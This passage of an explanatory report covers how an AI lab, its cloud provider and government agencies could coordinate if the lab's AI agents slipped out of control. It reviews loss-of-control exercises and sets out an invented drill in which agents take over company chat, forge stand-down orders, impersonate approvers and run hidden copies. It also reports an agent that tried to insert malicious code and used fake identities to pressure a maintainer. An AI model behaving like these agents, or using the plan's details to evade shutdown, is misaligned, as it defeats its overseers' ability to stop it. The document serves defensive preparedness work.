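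CISA's joint guidance on outages is meant to strike a similar balance. *Effective Communications Key to Handling Services Issues* (Hale, 2026) advises providers to give clear, timely and accurate information, consistent with operational security, law enforcement and containment, and to state what an incident is not. Commentary in Security Magazine gives a good reason for the last step. While the public speculates about a foreign attack, downstream operators may be deciding, without the information they need, whether to isolate their systems.

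Secrecy also suits a company that wants to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. After the July incident, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena, according to The Next Web. A lab's lawyers may therefore want fewer people informed than its responders need. One safeguard is to put a time limit on any delay, such as four hours, and require someone outside the lab to approve an extension. That person should have the victims' interests in mind and be on the lab's printed contact list before an incident.

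## How can a plan be tested, and what have exercises found?

Some numbers on a printed contact list will be out of date, and the simplest way to find out which is to call every number. The guide to the Department of Energy's *2026 Resilient Communications Drill* suggested that organisations pick a time in September and use at least two reserve channels to contact at least two offices they would need in an emergency. They could make the drill harder by giving staff no warning or by ruling out anything that needs the internet. In the guide's sample worksheet, a gas company employee fails to reach the state's emergency centre because the contact details are wrong. The guide also advises organisations to plan for two or three levels of communication that they can use, rather than four that exist only on paper.

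A drill like this tests equipment and lists. In a *tabletop exercise*, people meet to discuss what they would do in an invented emergency. In a *functional exercise*, they carry out the response with their real phones and procedures while organisers simulate the attack. Governments and research organisations have held both kinds on related problems, but none of the large exercises below appears to have let an adversary read or forge the responders' own messages.

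### Exercises on AI emergencies

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a tabletop exercise held in Washington on 8 April 2025. Players represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab, followed by signs of foreign interference and of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. They struggled to verify the intelligence and to decide how strong a response it justified. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events.

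The Institute for Security and Technology held another exercise that June, on loss of control at a lab. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) concludes from the two exercises that monitoring and response lag well behind what AI models can do. The institute also found that people poorly understood what loss of control could lead to. These findings are the organisers' impressions and include no times or counts that a later exercise could try to improve on.

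RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario is closer to the Friday case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports four two-hour runs of it, which began in spring 2025. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former US officials, acted as the president's senior security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

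The players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, but if an AI had escaped, they wanted China's help to contain it, and they could hardly do both. In every run, they also wanted to shut down selected machines but doubted that the government could.

The players in all four runs recommended responses that would require companies, foreign governments and civil society to work together. Players pointed out in only one run that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network, so the responders would need a channel they could trust. Players in the other runs may have thought of this without mentioning it, but if people can discuss a rogue AI for two hours without asking how they would communicate, they could also overlook the question in an emergency.

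*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on whatever the model's developer chose to tell them. An agency in the Friday case would likewise depend on what the lab told it, and the lab's own information might come from falsified logs.

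AI companies also hold exercises but have published little about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately rehearsing the public and political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. The executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and many people in the industry expect a major event within six to 12 months. The planning includes worst-case scenarios but concentrates on educating members of Congress. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may also practise containment and using backup communications, but the article mentions neither.

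### Exercises in which communications failed

CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) describes a functional exercise held that April, with more than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations taking part from their own workplaces. For three days, a fictional hacking group exploited badly configured cloud accounts, in some cases gaining full administrator access. Some organisations discovered that their main communication channel didn't work and that they had no documented backup. Others didn't know whom to contact, even inside their own organisation.

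Several large infrastructure companies and state governments concluded that they needed an out-of-band tool. They suggested Slack, among others, and thought people could also use the tool for everyday news about threats, so that it would be familiar in an emergency. But staff who use it every day may connect it to their company accounts and AI assistants, which would make it in-band.

The exercise also exposed a weakness in the link between customers and cloud providers. The providers had staff ready to help but received far fewer enquiries than they expected. CISA acknowledges that some customers didn't need help and that others hadn't yet discovered the attack when the exercise ended. However, many organisations had bought their cloud services through another company and had no direct contact at the provider. Most had not studied their contracts closely, and several did not fully understand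 how long recovering an account would take or what documents they would need. The lab in the Friday case should ask its provider about both in advance, because its agents might lock it out of its own account.

CISA also held two tabletop exercises in 2024 on security incidents involving AI systems and used them to prepare a playbook for voluntary information sharing.

GridEx, a North American exercise for the electricity industry, takes place every two years. According to the American Public Power Association, more than 370 organisations took part over two days in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, and a tabletop exercise followed on the third day. *GridEx VIII Update* (Figuli, 2025) lists the planned themes for members of PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States. A hostile state would attack substations and computer systems after wildfires and a heatwave, communications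 would be disrupted, and operators would lose one of their software tools.

The industry's reliability body published its lessons in March 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reports a recommendation that the organisations overseeing regional grids and the industry's coordinating council improve how they communicate with each other in a large emergency. The recommendation doesn't show whether calls failed, people lacked contacts, or nobody knew who should call whom.

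A useful way to test a plan is to cut off a channel, as the US armed forces recommend for their own units. Advice published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, calls for exercises that simulate the loss of satellite links and include periods when units may use only radio. It also calls for commanders to review afterwards how well the PACE plan worked. These exercises prepare units for a blocked channel, but not for one that AI agents are reading.

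False messages from an AI agent are a realistic scenario for an exercise. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent it was testing had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the agent created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer recognised the attempt and refused, but this single case is weak evidence of how tired staff on a night desk would respond.

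### What discussion leaves untested

In a tabletop exercise, a player can say "I'd call the cloud provider", and the discussion continues as if somebody had answered. The players don't find out whether the number is wrong, the phone's battery is dead or the night desk requires a contract number. Cyber Storm IX uncovered problems of this kind because participants had to carry out their response.

A tabletop exercise also removes two of the main difficulties in the Friday case. Everyone sits in one room, so no message gets lost, and the players can trust the person running the exercise. In RAND's scenario, an expert briefed the players and answered their questions, so no AI could distort what they knew.

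Organisers could add these difficulties with little effort by putting the lab, the provider and the agency in separate rooms and letting them communicate only by written notes. A person playing the agents would carry the notes and be free to copy, delay, lose or rewrite any of them. Players would soon learn which decisions depend on an unverified message, but the exercise wouldn't test whether their phones work.

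Discussion is a good way to find where a plan leaves it unclear who has authority. Asking "Who may stop the agents at 3 a.m.?" takes a minute and needs no equipment, and if three executives give different answers, the lab has found a serious fault. The lab should hold a discussion like this and correct the plan before asking four organisations to spend an evening testing it.

### An exercise hour by hour

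The invented exercise below tests the lab, its cloud provider, a government agency and a grid operator. The lab's agents take no part, and two people with a printed script play them instead. These two can read a practice copy of the company chat and send messages in anyone's name, either there or by email. The provider sets aside some machines in hall 3 that run harmless programs in place of the agents. The grid operator has a forecasting tool that the lab's agents help to run. Players know that the exercise will take place this month, but not on which evening.

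| Time | What happens | What a good team does |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | A card tells the engineer that agents control the company chat and that the lab's own pause control has stopped working. | The engineer writes nothing in the chat and sounds the alert on the reserve chat. The response leader checks the participant list, starts check-ins, and calls the provider and the agency on printed numbers. The agency verifies the call before warning the grid operator, which calls back, disconnects the forecasting tool and uses an older one. |
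| 19:00 | All four organisations receive a message in the security chief's name: "False alarm. The incident is over." | Nobody stands down or replies. The lab asks the chief on the reserve chat. The others wait for the codes that belong to an all-clear, and save the message as evidence. |
| 20:00 | A shutdown needs a second approver, but the chief's deputy doesn't answer. At 20:30 somebody calls the provider in the deputy's voice, approves the shutdown and claims to have lost the envelope. | The lab tries every route to the deputy for ten minutes, then turns to the next approver and sends somebody to the deputy's home. The provider refuses the caller and asks for another approver. Nobody accepts one approval instead of two. |
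| 21:00 | The provider receives a genuine order to cut power to hall 3 and a false one for hall 8, which serves a hospital. | The provider verifies each order by call-back and sealed codes, accepts the first and refuses the second. It tells the grid operator when a large load will disappear, and the grid operator calls back to check. |
| 22:00 | The machines in hall 3 are off, but the provider's list shows another copy running elsewhere. Later the agency sends the grid operator a genuine all-clear. | The lab stays on the reserve chat while the provider stops the copy and both replace its keys. They search for more copies before the agency sends the all-clear. The grid operator checks the codes and reconnects the tool. |

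The 19:00 message is tempting to believe because everyone would like to go home. Anyone who asks "Is it really over?" in the company chat fails the test, even if they don't believe the message, because the agents would learn from the question that the response is continuing.

The all-clear at 22:00 is genuine so that players can't succeed by refusing everything. A grid operator that distrusts every message would reject all the forgeries but also keep a useful tool switched off indefinitely.

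The deputy knows about the exercise and has switched off every phone. The organisers shouldn't tell the leader this, since the point is to see how long the lab waits. They need permission from the deputy to copy his or her voice, and they should delete the copy afterwards. A member of the exercise staff should stand beside the circuit breakers in case a player reaches for the wrong one.

The Department of Energy tells participants to begin every drill message by saying that it is an exercise. This prevents false alarms outside the drill, but an AI agent could add the same words to a real warning so that people ignore it. The organisers could give each organisation a secret code for that exercise, and recipients would treat any message labelled as an exercise but lacking the code as possibly real. Participants also need an agreed phrase, with its own code, for stopping the exercise if a real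 emergency begins.

### Measuring readiness

Four measures would let the organisations compare one exercise with the next. The results below are invented.

| Measure | How to count it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to assemble the deciding group | From the first alert until enough approvers to order a shutdown have passed an identity check | 47 minutes |
| Share of staff reached | Valid replies on the reserve chat within ten minutes, divided by everyone on the list | 17 of 25, or 68% |
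| True orders refused | Genuine orders that the recipient rejects or fails to carry out within an agreed time | 1 of 6 |
| False orders accepted | Forged orders that anybody acts on, even briefly | 0 of 5 |

The staff count should include people who are asleep or on holiday, because some staff may be in a real emergency too. An order that the provider carries out three hours late counts as refused, since the agents could keep running during that time. If assembling the group takes 47 minutes, the lab can't rely on it for a pause due within 30 minutes.

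The lab and the provider should judge the last two measures together, since a stricter check tends to improve one and worsen the other. In this example, the team should first find out why it refused the genuine one, because a torn envelope and a manager who didn't believe the approver need different remedies.

### How little a small test proves

Rejecting five forgeries out of five is weak evidence that a night desk is reliable. A desk that accepts 45% of forgeries would still reject five in a row about once in 20 attempts, since 0.55^5 is about 0.05.

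Thirty correct rejections would be better evidence. If the desk accepted 10% of forgeries, the chance of seeing none accepted in 30 trials would be 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%. That is unlikely but possible, so a true rate of about 10% remains plausible. The table gives the highest rate that would produce no accepted forgeries at least 5% of the time.

| Forged orders, none accepted | True rate of acceptance could still be about |
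|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 20 trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

A rate of 10% would be dangerous because an adversary can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of seven attempts would probably succeed. The provider should therefore stop taking orders by telephone after a set number have failed, and ask the lab to send somebody.

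With five forged orders every three months, the lab would need 15 years of large exercises to collect 300 trials. Short test calls are much easier to run, and one forged order a week, mixed with genuine ones, would provide 30 trials in about seven months. But the same few people would answer most of the calls and would come to expect them, so the desk would do better on these tests than on a night when nobody expected a forgery.

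The calculation also assumes that the test forgeries resemble the real ones. A script written by the lab's security team may leave out the trick that would work, while a capable agent could study the desk and choose the approach most likely to fool it. The lab can vary the tests by asking an outside team to design some of them.

Small tests are much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If the desk accepts 10% of forgeries, there is about a 96% chance that it will accept at least one in 30 trials. A single accepted forgery shows the provider that something needs fixing, and the recording of the call may show what went wrong.

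### Keeping exercise records from the agents

The report written after an exercise records which executive never answers at night, how long the provider waits before it acts and which check the night desk skipped. AI agents may find that report among the lab's other documents, or learn the plan from calendar invitations, participants' emails or an AI note-taker at the debriefing.

Confidentiality labels offer little protection. Figuli's slides are marked "Confidential: Limited External Use", but they were available on PJM's website. They are dated five months before GridEx and give its days, hours and main themes. The disclosure probably did little harm, because the attackers were imaginary and players needed time to prepare. At a lab, agents could use the same information to identify the night when staff would be most likely to mistake a real alarm for a drill.

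A public report could also end up in the training data of future models, because developers train on large amounts of public text. If the lab published the exact period of silence after which its provider acts, a later model might learn it during training, without having to search for it.

The lab shouldn't keep everything secret, however. It can share general lessons like CISA's finding that some organisations had no second channel, which helps others to prepare and gives an adversary little that it couldn't guess. It can withhold its telephone numbers, codes, meeting place, exact triggers and any weakness it hasn't fixed. Similarly, in the energy drill, the Department of Energy leaves the worksheets, which record who contacted whom and how, with the participating organisations, and uses their feedback only to identify overall trends.

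For its own records, the lab can use a printed script and handwritten notes, hold the debriefing in a room without devices, and keep one copy of the report in a safe. It should replace every code and phrase that players used. Repairs will need ordinary work orders, but the lab can leave out what the equipment is for, as in "replace the battery in phone 12."

Too much secrecy would defeat the plan, since people can't follow instructions they have never seen. Each participant could keep a card with only their own tasks, while the response leader and a deputy know the whole plan. The lab should still assume some of the plan will leak. It can test how much a leak would matter by giving last year's exercise report to the people who play the agents. If they can then get a false order accepted, the plan relies too much on secrecy.

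Regular drills may also help conceal a real response. If executives go to the meeting place several times a year, agents that notice them leaving can't be sure that anyone has discovered a problem.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a lab is ready, because a lab that has never tested its plan can give the same reason for publishing nothing as one that tests every month. An independent auditor could attend the exercise, check the counts and publish the date and the four measures once the lab has fixed the faults.
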